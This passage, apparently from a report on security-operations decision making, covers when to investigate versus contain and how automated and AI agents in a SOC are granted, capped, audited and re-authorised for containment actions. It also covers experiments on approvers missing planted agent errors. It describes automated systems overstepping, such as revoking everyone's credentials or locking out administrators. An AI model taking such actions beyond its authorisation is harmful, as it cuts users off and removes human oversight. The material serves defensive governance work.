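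A summary of recent readings stays valid as evidence for 4 to 15 minutes, an alert for 10, and a trace result for 15. If a defender collects evidence slowly, the first item can expire before the last one arrives.

At 9,908 moments in these incidents, the simulator saved the exact state of the plant, tried each of 4 to 35 possible actions from there, and recorded the penalty over up to three hours. A shutdown added 100 points, a repair 2 and a trace 0.2. Mohammadi Ruzbahani scored the results in two ways. The first used only the fault that had occurred. The second added a twin simulation with the same history but the other fault, and weighted the two outcomes by how likely each fault was given the defender's evidence.

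With the true cause known, gathering evidence was the best choice in only 1.1% to 1.3% of all decisions. The second score differs from the first only in the link-or-module cases, which the study calls ambiguous, but there it changes the answer considerably.

| Ambiguous decisions | Gathering best, true cause known | Gathering best, given what the defender could know |
|---|---|---|
| Natural set | 1.6% | 15.5% |
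| Stress set, with a backup channel | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| Stress set, no backup channel | 1.8% | 33.1% |

The stress set deliberately contains more incidents in which the choice matters, so 33.1% is not an estimate of how often a real plant should investigate first. The backup channel carries the same readings by another route, and switching to it takes about a minute. Switching helps whichever fault is present, so there is less reason to identify the fault first.

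Nearly all the benefit of gathering more evidence came from the two-minute trace. The 20-minute field check and the 15-minute referral to a human operator were never the best choice. The simulated defender ignored the operator's answer when it chose its next steps, so the referral result is not evidence against asking people.

Gathering too much evidence also caused losses. The best decision rule trained on this data gathered more evidence in 47% of the 75 stress-set test decisions where acting immediately was better by at least ten points. On separate data, requiring a predicted advantage of at least one point before gathering more evidence cut that share from 37% to 25% and barely changed the overall loss.

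A rule that never investigated made the right choice between gathering more evidence and acting 86% of the time in the stress set, because acting is usually right. But it lost more than three times as many points as the trained rule. A SOC that grades its analysts by the percentage of correct decisions would miss that difference.

### Why hindsight undervalues investigation

The server table shows why the hindsight figures are low. Checking cost $50,000 if the program was ransomware and $40,000 if it was harmless, while the right immediate action, isolating the server in the first case or leaving it alone in the second, cost nothing. A reviewer who knows how the incident ended looks at only one column and sees the check as a mistake, because checking is the cheapest choice only for someone who doesn't yet know which column applies.

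After-incident reviews have the same bias when reviewers use the true cause to judge what the analyst should have done. They fault an analyst who spent two minutes checking during a real attack and praise one who guessed correctly. A fairer approach is to list the explanations the analyst could not yet rule out at the time of the decision and estimate the consequences of each option under each explanation. A log of decision states and missing evidence lets reviewers do this months later.

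The bias affects judgments of single decisions. Mohammadi Ruzbahani shows that it cancels out when a reviewer compares the average cost of two policies over many incidents, as long as neither policy was fitted to those incidents. This comparison is hard to make with real records because they include only the outcome of the action someone took.

Training data raises a similar problem. In the stress set, a rule trained on the weighted outcomes lost 11% less than one trained on outcomes under the true cause, and 27% less in ambiguous decisions with no backup channel. The two rules did not clearly differ in the natural set. Labelling each case with the single cause its evidence favoured gave worse results than using the true cause. A SOC that trains software on old tickets, each closed with one diagnosis, could make this mistake without noticing.

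All of these incidents were faults or disturbances, so no one was forging evidence or reacting to the defender. An intruder could freeze the same readings on purpose and then fake the result of the trace, in which case the trace's 97% accuracy would no longer apply. In a security incident, a less accurate check may therefore be more useful if the intruder can't tamper with it. The weights also came from the simulator's own probabilities, which no SOC has.

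### Acting when belief passes a threshold

A real investigation involves many checks, and the attacker acts between them. Researchers often model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has a hidden state, such as whether an intruder is present, a set of actions with penalties, and observations, such as alerts, that depend on the state without revealing it. The defender's belief is the probability of each state given everything seen so far. With two states, each observation multiplies the odds of an attack by how many times more likely that observation is during an attack than without one. For example, the 90% accurate check on the server turned even odds into nine to one.

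*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) models a defender who repeatedly chooses between watching for another 30 seconds and taking a defensive action. The paper proves that if there is only one action to take, the best policy is to keep watching until the estimated probability of an intrusion reaches a threshold, then act. In a small numerical example in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the threshold is about 0.357, so the defender should act even when an intrusion is somewhat less likely than not.

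For the same costs, this threshold is at least as high as the cost rule's, because a defender who waits can still act later. In the server example, a single quick check raised the threshold for immediate isolation from 44% to 88%.

When several actions are taken in a fixed order, each has its own threshold, lowest for the first and highest for the last. The proof requires, roughly, that more alerts are always stronger evidence of an intrusion. In the test network, the first action revoked user certificates, the second blocked suspicious addresses, and the third blocked the gateway and cut off every customer. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) restates the result: if acting is right at a given belief with few actions left, it is also right at that belief with more left. The thresholds therefore depend on how many actions remain, so the response starts mildly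 only if the playbook puts the mild actions first.

Hammar and Stadler trained software to find the thresholds over 10,000 simulated episodes and then tested it on an emulated network with 31 components. The software stopped nearly every intrusion, rarely acted before one had begun, and did much better than a policy of acting on every alert. It acted too early more often against the two stealthier attackers, whose activity produced alerts much like those from ordinary traffic. Because the attackers followed a fixed script, the tests can't show how well the thresholds would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

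A single belief is also not enough when several machines may be compromised. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, simulated a defender who could reset any of three control-room computers or either of two water-tank processes. A learned strategy that tracked a belief about each component consistently beat a rule that reset the component with the highest score above its threshold. They set those thresholds directly from the cost of a reset, so a better-tuned rule might have narrowed the gap.

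Mohammadi Ruzbahani also tried a threshold rule in the chemical plant. The rule traced the link if neither fault had reached a probability of about 75% to 80%, and otherwise treated the more likely fault. Even with exact probabilities, it lost 70% more than the trained rule in the stress set. Most of the gap came from its fixed choice of response, and little came from its threshold for investigating.

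### Planning the response with a language model

A language model can propose responses as well as decide when to take them. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, trained a small model to read the logs and estimate which of six goals the response has reached, including containment, preserving evidence and restoring service. The model proposes three actions, simulates three possible recoveries after each, and picks the action with the shortest average recovery. If the next alerts differ from the ones it predicted, a larger model, GPT-5.2, revises the guess about the attacker's methods.

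On incident logs from four datasets, this planner recovered up to 23% faster than three leading models from 2025, with speed measured in actions rather than minutes. Each action counted as one unit, or two if GPT-5.2 judged it superfluous, and a plan that never reached full recovery counted as 20. The planner took about 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan, which would use up the entire deadline in the server example.

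An earlier planner, described in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), achieved recovery times up to 22% shorter than those of leading models at the time. Its probability of hallucinating an action has a proven upper limit, which more planning time can make as small as desired under certain assumptions. Extra planning can therefore serve as a check against hallucinated actions, but it is useful only if the better plan arrives in time.

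The planner by Gao and colleagues doesn't address whether to gather evidence or act when an attack is suspected but not confirmed, because it starts from an incident that someone has already identified as an attack. Its instructions also put containment before information gathering, so the tests don't show whether the reverse order would sometimes be better.

### Which check to run and when to stop

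Investigators can fail by running poor checks or by never finishing. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, tested these failures separately. HESP is a control program that supervises a small language model during triage. It keeps a probability for each possible cause of an alert and updates it after every check, using tables of how often each check gives each result under each cause. It then ranks the remaining checks by how much they should reduce the uncertainty:

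expected gain = *H*(now) − Σ *P*(*o*) × *H*(after *o*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits that is zero when one cause is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The sum runs over the possible results *o* of the check. HESP scores each check by dividing its gain by its cost, then runs the check with the highest score. It stops when the most likely cause reaches 80% probability and at least one current observation supports that cause.

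In one test, an alert reported a spike in failed logins and web errors, and each of nine possible explanations started with a probability of 11%. HESP checked where the traffic came from and what it requested. Both looked normal, which left three explanations at about 33% each. A third check found an administration panel open to the internet without a password, which raised the probability of that explanation to 97%. The language model had proposed checking the login records at all three steps. At the third step, those records offered 0.04 bits of information per unit of cost, compared with 0.86 for the panel.

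Liu and Wang ran 7,272 episodes with five models across four studies. The table shows the share of cases in the last study that ended with both the correct cause and an observation that only this cause produces.

| Who picks the checks | Who can stop | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 8% | 0% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Model | Model or HESP | 69% | 86% | 82% | 89% | 83% |
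| HESP | Model | 93% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| HESP | Model or HESP | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% | 88% |

Llama 8B never reached a conclusion by itself. In an earlier study, it chose another check in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when no checks remained. Adding only a stopping rule fixed most of that. Qwen 7B needed support with both decisions. HESP without a language model also reached 92%, at the lowest cost of any arrangement.

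Two of the larger models did better when they decided for themselves when to stop. HESP's remaining failures were correct diagnoses reached by eliminating the alternatives, which the scoring rejected for lack of direct evidence. The two models kept going until that evidence appeared. Gathering more evidence is useful when nothing gets worse in the meantime, as in these tests, which had a budget for checks but no attacker working towards a deadline.

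HESP's ranking also differs from a ranking by value of information. It favours a check that separates two kinds of attack even if the SOC would isolate the same server for both, in which case *V* is zero or less. Its 80% threshold ignores the consequences of acting or waiting, and is far too high for isolating a laptop. These choices are reasonable for triage, since Liu and Wang built HESP to give analysts a diagnosis, but a SOC deciding on containment should rank its checks by *V*.

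The findings come from 24 tasks in an artificial environment where the same cause nearly always had the same effects and nobody tampered with the evidence. The tables came from practice runs in that environment. When the models estimated the tables themselves, completion fell to between 7% and 38%.

### Buying time with a holding action

If a useful check takes longer than the attack, the SOC can try to delay the damage. The 25-minute check on the server came too late to help. Suppose the ransomware needs an outside instruction before it starts, and blocking the server's outgoing connections for half an hour would keep that instruction from arriving. The check would again save $155,000, less the cost of the block. If the block worked only 70% of the time, the saving would be $87,500 before that cost. A delaying measure therefore has to be reliable and much cheaper than full containment.

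Some holding actions also produce evidence. In the chemical plant, switching to the backup channel would restore the readings if the link had failed and leave them frozen if the module was at fault. If the program on the server responds to the block by trying a series of other addresses, it is probably not an ordinary update. But a block can also hide evidence, because once the SOC has cut off the program's traffic, a quiet network no longer suggests that the program is harmless.

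CISA (2020), the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists acting on affected systems too early as a common mistake in incident response, because the intruder may notice and change tactics. It also warns that blocking the intruder's servers can stop defenders from seeing what the intruder is doing, and that resetting passwords early may fail because the intruder probably has several logins. TechTarget adds that responders who act before saving the data can lose the contents of a machine's memory.

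These warnings matter most in espionage cases, where the intruder probably has other ways in. Secrecy helps much less when ransomware is minutes from encrypting a server. Even then, a person controlling the ransomware might react to the block by starting the encryption early, so the SOC can't assume that a holding action leaves the original deadline unchanged.

A SOC can act with less risk of alerting the attacker by protecting the attacker's target and leaving the attacker's connection alone. For example, blocking backup deletion for an hour limits the damage from ransomware, and the intruder may not notice until they try to delete the backups. If the deadline allows, the analyst can first copy the machine's memory to preserve evidence.

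A holding action, such as a temporary block, should last only as long as it takes to finish the check it allows and act on the result. Half an hour is enough for a 25-minute check and any isolation that follows. If the last check doesn't resolve the case, a person should decide what to do next, because if the SOC keeps renewing the block, it imposes lasting containment that nobody chose.

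## Authorising actions in advance and withdrawing that authority

Blocking a server's outgoing connections for half an hour helps only if the block starts in time, and the person with authority to approve it may be asleep at 2 a.m. That person can authorise the block in advance, but the limits then have to be precise enough for software to follow. A written permission for the staff laptops in the earlier examples might look like this.

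| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of security, by name |
| Action | Isolate the device from the network, and nothing else |
| Assets | Staff laptops, except those of the on-call responders |
| Times | Always, except during a registered software rollout |
| Evidence | At least one signal that the suspected intruder couldn't have written |
| Limit | Ten an hour, after which the software pages an analyst |
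| Undo | One-click release, rehearsed monthly; automatic release after four hours |
| Expiry | 90 days, or any change of model |

At the earlier figure of $2,000 for a wrongful isolation, the hourly limit caps the cost of mistakes at $20,000 an hour.

An action within the limits of a standing permission may still have to wait. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may place orders worth up to $10,000. The system still holds an $8,000 order if a required compliance clearance hasn't arrived. Software with permission to isolate laptops should likewise wait if it can't reach the register of software rollouts.

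The owner also has to accept the risk of everything the permission allows. *AI-GRACE* (2026) requires this decision to cover simultaneous actions and their total exposure. It also requires, as separate conditions, that the technology works and that law, contracts and policy allow its use. The risk is easier to accept when the permission covers only laptops than when it covers a whole network. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of automation in IT operations, expects greater authority to be granted through many narrow permissions rather than one broad one.

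### Limits on assets, times, data and responses

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts its limits from the operational design domain used for self-driving cars. This is the set of conditions, such as roads and weather, in which a car may drive itself. The security version has four dimensions, and permission depends on their combination, so the software might be allowed to isolate a machine on Tuesday but not during Saturday's migration. The paper gives the following example for a company's SOC.

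| Dimension | Within the permission | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production devices, test identities | Production login roles, customer-facing services |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policy for several customers |

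At any moment the software is also in one of four control states. In the advisory state, it proposes actions and a person decides whether to take them. In the reversible state, it acts alone if it can undo the action within a set time. The high-impact state covers actions that need permission in advance and a review afterwards, such as freezing the account that a critical program uses. The halt state reduces the software's authority to a minimum. An operator must be able to trigger a halt through at least two independent channels, since an intruder may have disabled one.

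High-impact actions on identities, customer-facing systems or policies shared between customers need two approvers. For identities, these are the SOC supervisor and the owner of the identity system. Although the high-impact state has "automated" in its name, some of its most important actions still need human approval.

A second approver helps only if they judge independently, because one who copies the first only adds delay. Under the cost rule, asking for approval is worthwhile when *f* < *s*(1 − *F*), where *f* is the share of mistakes approved, *s* is the share of correct actions approved, and *F* is the share of the loss that becomes unavoidable during the decision. If one approver lets through half of the mistakes and approves 90% of correct actions, asking is worthwhile when *F* is below 44%. Two independent approvers with the same rates let through 25% of mistakes and approve 81%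 of correct actions, which raises the limit to 69%. But finding two people takes longer.

Kang and colleagues test the scheme on a hypothetical false alarm. Software with reversible authority detects files being renamed in bulk on a critical application server. It isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account its programs use. The renaming was part of an approved migration, and customers lose a service. The logs, the human override and the rollback all pass the audit, but the action fails the check on limits because the software had no information about the migration. Kang and colleagues assign most of the responsibility to the organisation that deployed the software. They propose dropping to the advisory state whenever change information is missing, requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and suspending the authority after repeated false alarms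 on the same class of critical asset.

Falling back to advice is the most useful of these remedies, because software can't account for a migration window that nobody entered. The second remedy is weaker than it looks, because a migration that renames thousands of files also rewrites them, so two signs of ransomware may have one harmless cause. The scheme also has an exception that temporarily allows production machines to be isolated when there is a severe ransomware signal and a recent integrity check. Bulk renaming could be such a signal, so the exception might permit the mistake that the limits were meant to prevent. The scenario also treats freezing the program's account as reversible, although the scheme's definition puts it in the high-impact state.

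Suspending automatic containment during maintenance also gives an intruder who can read the schedule a good time to attack. Exempting only the migration tool and the folders it is due to touch would leave the rest of the server covered.

In a second scenario, maintenance puts clocks out of step, one-time login codes start to fail, and software with too much authority revokes everyone's credentials. A cap on the number of affected accounts would have limited this mistake, as it would have limited the Entra lockouts. Kang and colleagues reasoned through both scenarios on paper and didn't test SecODD in a working SOC, so the passes and failures illustrate how an audit would work.

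### Two systems that act on standing permission

Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, built a system for educational networks, where many users may share one internet address. Fixed rules rate the risk of each alert. The system may immediately restrict the source address of a high-risk alert if current policy allows it and the address isn't on a protected list. A medium-risk alert needs an administrator's approval. A low-risk alert goes on a watchlist, and repeated activity can escalate it. A small language model writes advice but can't change the rating, choose the playbook or operate the firewall.

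The system checks the protected list when an alert arrives and again just before it acts, so an address added in between is still safe. Its blocks expire. If the system crashes during an action, it checks whether the firewall rule is in place when it restarts. If it can't tell whether the action took effect, it holds the incident for a person instead of repeating the action. It records approval separately from the result so that nobody assumes an approved block is working, as Hospital C assumed its antivirus software's clean-up had worked.

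All 96 functional tests passed, including 30 of the rating rules, 10 of human approval and 12 of creating and removing firewall rules. The system processed 100 alerts in 14 seconds, but they all came from protected addresses, so neither the model nor the firewall was used. Eight medium-risk alerts arriving together took just over five minutes because the model could handle only one at a time and had to write its advice before the administrator received the request.

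That advice hardly justified the delay. In a comparison using ten invented cases, each run three times, the rules and stored reference text alone met every automatic validity criterion in all 30 runs. With the model added, only 18 of 30 runs did, and the analysis took 38 seconds longer on average. The system could send the request first and attach the advice later.

The tests used simulated alerts on one computer, and Huynh and colleagues set the risk thresholds themselves. The results are good evidence that the software acts within its permission, but they don't measure how often a high-risk rating would be wrong on a real campus.

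Automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender has been used far more in practice. Microsoft says it combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, then acts on the assets the attacker seems to control. It can disable an account, or leave the account active and block its use on protected machines. It can also make other machines refuse traffic from a suspicious device or address.

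Microsoft introduced the newest action, which isolates a device, as a preview in May 2026. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the isolation applies to end-user workstations and lifts automatically after a set period. In a case Microsoft published about the sales company QNET, isolation came 128 seconds after the first detection, and the software took 102 of those seconds to reach its decision. An approver would have had to answer almost instantly to match that time. However, Microsoft chose to publish this success, so readers can't tell from it how the feature usually performs.

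Microsoft says it maintains a confidence of 99% or higher for containment actions. It defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, which is the share of their detections that are real attacks, measured on production data. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the software stops, or how often it picks the right machine during a real attack, which the models in OpenSec usually failed to do. It also pools many customers, so a company whose administrators use unusual tools may have a higher share of false detections.

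Staff can undo every action. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how to release a device or re-enable an account from the incident page. Microsoft also warns that other automation can undo an action by accident. For example, a script that keeps every current employee's account enabled might reactivate one that Defender has just disabled.

Customers can exempt particular users, device groups and internet addresses from attack disruption, although Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it. Attack disruption acts without approval even on device groups set to "require approval for all folders". Only the "no automated response" setting exempts a device group, and it also turns off automated investigation. A customer has to open a support case to opt out of the feature altogether. In Huynh's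 system an administrator sets the policy that allows fast containment, whereas a Defender customer can grant the same authority by leaving the default settings unchanged.

### When approval or permission becomes a formality

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that approving each action becomes "theatre" at machine speed. People who watch a system that is usually right stop checking it carefully. An approval step that takes minutes in a process that takes seconds also looks like a bottleneck, and somebody eventually removes it. Ghanem therefore proposes that an accountable person decide in advance what the software may do. The software can then act within those limits without further approval, while staff can stop it and review a sample of its actions afterwards. It must wait for approval before taking any action outside the limits, and may not take one that is too urgent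 to wait.

Ghanem sorts actions by how much harm a mistake would do, how easy the action is to reverse, how urgent it is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the evidence. Under this scheme, temporarily blocking an address qualifies for advance permission, as does isolating a production machine if staff have tested its automatic restoration. The example permission in SecODD instead requires two approvers for production assets. The cost rule can favour either approach, depending on how much of the loss remains after restoration.

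In the framework's text, an action must be reversible to qualify for advance permission, but the formal rule also allows an irreversible action if it is urgent and an independent check supports it. For containment, requiring reversibility is safer. Vallabhaneni and colleagues also limit their software to reversible actions when it works alone.

Ghanem hypothesises, without having run an experiment, that when there are many actions, reviewing a sample catches more errors than approving every one. A random review of one action in ten can find at most about a tenth of the individual mistakes, so it would catch more of them only if approvers missed more than about nine in ten. Sampling is better suited to finding a faulty rule, which causes the same mistake repeatedly, but reviewers would find the rule only after someone had already lost access to a machine or an account.

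Permission given in advance can be equally meaningless if nobody revisits it. An administrator posting as redherring on a Microsoft forum asked about an automatic action against a user account, and guessed that the capability might have "been enabled for a while". Another user identified it as attack disruption. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a 2025 incident in which Defender disabled a user's account and restricted logins on several devices after the user entered a password on a fake website. Analysts mistook these actions for a spreading attack, which led to an emergency escalation to the security leadership. At both organisations, the people on duty had not decided what the software should be allowed to do.

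Allowing software to act on threats under settings nobody has reviewed may still be better than not allowing it to act at all. The HSE left its antivirus software in monitor mode with nobody to answer the alerts, and even the vendor's default settings would probably have protected it better. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO Online that automatic containment matters most to organisations with too few security staff, but that attackers can exploit it if nobody tunes it.

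An expiry date forces the owner to reconsider the permission, provided that renewal takes more than a click. Renewal could require the owner to review how many actions the software took, its mistakes, how long each reversal took and any change to the software since the last renewal. If nobody renews the permission, the software should go back to asking for approval, after enough warning for the SOC to arrange cover.

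### Trial runs, rehearsed rollback and caps

Before software gets permission to act, it can run without acting and record what it would have done. Huynh's system has such a mode, and Microsoft tests new detectors this way before a wide release. Analysts then compare each proposed action with the true cause of the alert. They should reach their own verdict before seeing the proposal, because otherwise they may just agree with it. A trial run can't show how an intruder would react to containment, or whether the software can successfully undo its actions.

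Testing the undo means isolating a real but unimportant machine and timing its return to service. If the rehearsal fails or takes longer than the permission allows, Kang and colleagues suspend the software's authority until a new rehearsal succeeds. The rehearsal should include the applications that depend on the machine, since a server can be back on the network long before its database is usable. It should also cover the loss of the tool that performs the undo. In a lab test reported by CSO Online, Defender disabled every account in a small simulated company, including the administrator's, so nobody could log in to reverse this. An emergency account that the software can't disable would have prevented the lockout, but such an account needs close monitoring because an intruder would want it too.

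A cap on how many machines the software may isolate limits the damage when it is wrong about many at once, but slows containment in a real outbreak. If ransomware reaches 400 laptops and the software may isolate ten an hour, 390 are still connected after the first hour unless somebody raises the limit. The system therefore has to page someone who can raise it when the cap is reached. An attacker could also use up the cap with decoys. Separate caps for each site or department would at least keep decoys in one office from blocking containment in another.

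The SOC also needs a rule for withdrawing authority after mistakes. If it suspends authority after the first mistake, software that is wrong 1% of the time has a 63% chance of being suspended within 100 actions. If it waits for a third mistake in 100 actions, that chance falls to about 8%, while software with a 5% error rate would still be suspended 88% of the time. The three-mistake limit is reasonable for laptops, but for a hospital system a single wrongful isolation is reason enough to stop and investigate. In either case, the SOC can suspend only the permission that failed and leave the others in place. Otherwise, an intruder who learned that one false alarm turns off all automatic containment could deliberately cause one.

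### How many correct actions justify a permission

A good record is evidence of a low error rate only if it is long enough. Suppose the software's actions are wrong with probability *e*, independently of one another. The chance of *n* correct actions in a row is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To bound the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the SOC needs a run so long that software with a 1% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

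0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The answer is 299 actions, or about 300. In general, *n* actions without a mistake put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate. The waiting times below are for the 16 automatic actions a day in Canale's simulation and, for comparison, an action that a SOC takes once a week.

| Error rate to rule out | Correct actions needed, with no mistakes | At 16 a day | At one a week |
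|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2 days | 7 months |
| 5% | 59 | 4 days | 14 months |
| 1% | 299 | 19 days | Nearly 6 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 months | 58 years |

A 1% error rate is much stricter than the cost rule requires for laptops, but it suits servers better. A SOC rarely isolates servers, however, so a long record takes the most time to build for the actions that most need one. Trial runs and staged attacks can add cases, and a vendor can pool cases from many customers, as Microsoft does. Without enough cases, the SOC should keep requiring approval to isolate servers or use a narrower action that does less harm when it is wrong.

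The SOC also has to set the size of the test before seeing the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which works out such limits for AI agents, warns that a rule chosen after seeing the outcomes needs its own calibration. A plan that tolerates one mistake needs 473 actions. If a SOC plans for 299, sees one mistake and then continues to 473, software with a 1% error rate passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Restarting the count after every mistake until 299 correct actions come in a row is worse, because any software that is sometimes right will eventually pass. Software with a 1% error rate would pass after about 1,900 actions on average.

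The count is also meaningful only if the cases are separate and their outcomes have been verified. A hundred isolations triggered by one faulty update should count as roughly one case. An isolation may have been wrong even if nobody complained, so someone has to establish what happened on the machine. Results from 300 ordinary infections are poor evidence of how the software will handle an intruder who studies it and tries to mislead it.

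### Changes that restart the count

The calculation assumes a constant error rate. A new model or environment may change that rate, so the statistical count has to restart from zero after either change. In Barnes's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a wrongful containment in about twice as many episodes as Sonnet 4.5. A SOC that had built up a record with the older model would have learned little about the newer one. A change of environment can matter as much. The share of attacks that Canale's detection software found roughly halved when the simulated company grew tenfold.

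In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose setting two boundaries when a person grants permission. The first is a list of changes that leave the permission in force. Any other change suspends the permission before the next action, even if that action is harmless. The second is a ceiling on what the software may do under the permission. Below the ceiling, the software's authority can shrink freely and grow with good evidence, but raising the ceiling requires a new decision by a person. For example, the head of security might set a ceiling of 30 laptop isolations an hour, start the software at five, and allow it up to 30 once it has a good record.

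They prove that the software can't exceed the ceiling as long as a separate monitor checks every action, knows the most that each action can do, and is beyond the software's control. The proof doesn't cover whether an action within the ceiling is wise. They also caution against giving software more authority based on evidence it supplies itself. If it labels its own isolations as correct, that record may help with scheduling reviews but shouldn't be the reason for expanding its authority.

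Permission can become outdated even when the model stays the same. Zhang and Zhang list changes to watch for, including new tools, new instructions, stored memories, helper agents and a move to a task with more serious consequences. An existing command may also start to do more. Microsoft (2026) announced that from mid-October security teams could apply an action such as disabling an account to all of a person's linked accounts in a single step. Anyone who had authorised that action when it affected one account would need to decide again whether to allow it.

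Not every change requires another 300 live actions. The list of changes that leave the permission in force can include a corrected spelling in a notification. For a new model, the SOC can spend a day replaying recorded incidents and comparing the model's choices with the known outcomes, then let it act under a low cap while new cases accumulate. Replay helps find obvious regressions, but it can't test the model against attacks that nobody had recorded.

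Customers who buy a service may not know when to restart the count of actions. Microsoft changes its models and detectors continuously rather than in single releases, so a Defender customer can't collect 300 actions from one fixed version. The customer has to rely on Microsoft's pooled precision figure for how often the software's actions are correct, but can still test local effects by rehearsing the release of a device and checking which accounts the exclusions protect.

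## Preparing the approval request and testing the approver

When a new model resets the count, the SOC goes back to asking a person for approval before the software isolates a server. That protects the server only if the person rejects the software's mistakes. People often don't, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. Several recent experiments measured how many machine errors people let through, including one with professional security analysts.

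### Microsoft's trial with planted mistakes

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts reports of phishing (deceptive emails meant to steal passwords or install malware). In the trial, 167 analysts from outside the company each judged whether 25 emails that Microsoft staff had reported were malicious or harmless.

Bono divided the analysts at random into three groups. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdict and written reasons, with the emails it had judged malicious at the front of the queue. The 59 in the "blind" group got the same order but didn't know that an agent had chosen it. The 52 in the control group got a random order and no help.

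The agent had classified every email in the pool correctly, so Bono planted errors. Each queue included one harmless email labeled "malicious" and one malicious email labeled "harmless". The false verdicts came with plausible reasons. For instance, a malicious email imitating Microsoft 365 carried the reasons the agent had given for clearing a genuine one. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct.

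The table gives the share of answers that matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have reached the same answer unaided.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% | 6 points, not significant |
| "Malicious", false | 54% | 48% | 6 points, not significant |
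| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| "Harmless", false | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. The data support this in that the verdicts barely changed the analysts' answers, and the aware group spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group did. But an approval gate has to stop mistakes, whatever causes the approver to miss them. If each "malicious" verdict had been a request for containment, the aware analysts would have approved 54% of the false alarms, mostly because these emails also fooled people who had no agent. With those error rates, asking for approval is better under the cost rule only if less than about 39% of the loss becomes unavoidable during the decision.

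The effect of a false "malicious" verdict is also uncertain, because each analyst saw only one such verdict and the groups were small. The data are compatible with anything from a 13-point reduction in missed errors to a 25-point increase.

The scoring may have encouraged analysts to accept false alarms. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email, so calling an email malicious earned more points on average whenever its chance of being malicious was above 20%. An analyst who believed the stated 80% accuracy needed strong contrary evidence to put the chance below 20%. This weighting is reasonable for phishing reports, but an approver deciding whether to take a payment server offline should be more willing to reject the request.

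False "harmless" verdicts misled analysts, who missed the attack nearly three times as often as those who worked alone. Bono takes this as a reason to let the agent close the emails it labels harmless, since analysts mostly agree with it anyway. But analysts still caught 54% of the planted attacks, and an agent closing emails by itself would have caught none of them. Whether that justifies having analysts review these emails depends on how long the review takes.

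The aware group spent 1.8 minutes on each harmless email and 2.8 minutes on each malicious one, or about 50 minutes on the queue. Bono's table labels these times as seconds, but they only make sense as minutes. Reviewing the 20 emails marked harmless took roughly 37 minutes and caught about half an attack on average, so each attack caught took a little over an hour of work. That could be worthwhile for the mailboxes of people who approve payments, but not for every mailbox.

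Microsoft sells this agent. The analysts were only classifying email and had no machines to isolate or colleagues to phone. Bono also compares error rates only between the aware and control groups. The blind group's error rates would have helped separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the queue's order, because the aware group always saw the false "harmless" verdict after the emails marked malicious.

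### An AI assistant in a working SOC

Analysts handling real alerts were more willing to overrule the software. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The team built an assistant that looks up evidence and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action, but can't change any system. The study covers 108 alerts that six other analysts chose to run through the assistant between late April and the end of July 2026.

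The analysts reused at least part of the draft for 91% of the alerts, but they kept its verdict for only 67%. They deleted the recommended action in 34 cases, nearly a third of the total, and never added a stronger one. They usually kept the evidence in those 34 reports, so a SOC that measured trust by how much of the text analysts kept would have missed their disagreement with the recommended action.

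Many of the disagreements came from analysts' local knowledge. The assistant rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those involved the same tunnelling service, which lets people reach their own computers from outside. Students at the university often used it, but none of the assistant's tools could show that this was normal. An approver with such knowledge can correct mistakes that a more careful reading of the same evidence would not reveal.

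However, nobody independently verified whether the analysts were right. In 26 cases they also removed the assistant's stated uncertainty before filing the report, so a later approver would see a firm conclusion and not know that the assistant had been unsure. The six analysts were among the SOC's more experienced staff, and they chose which alerts to give the assistant, so the rates may not apply to the whole alert queue.

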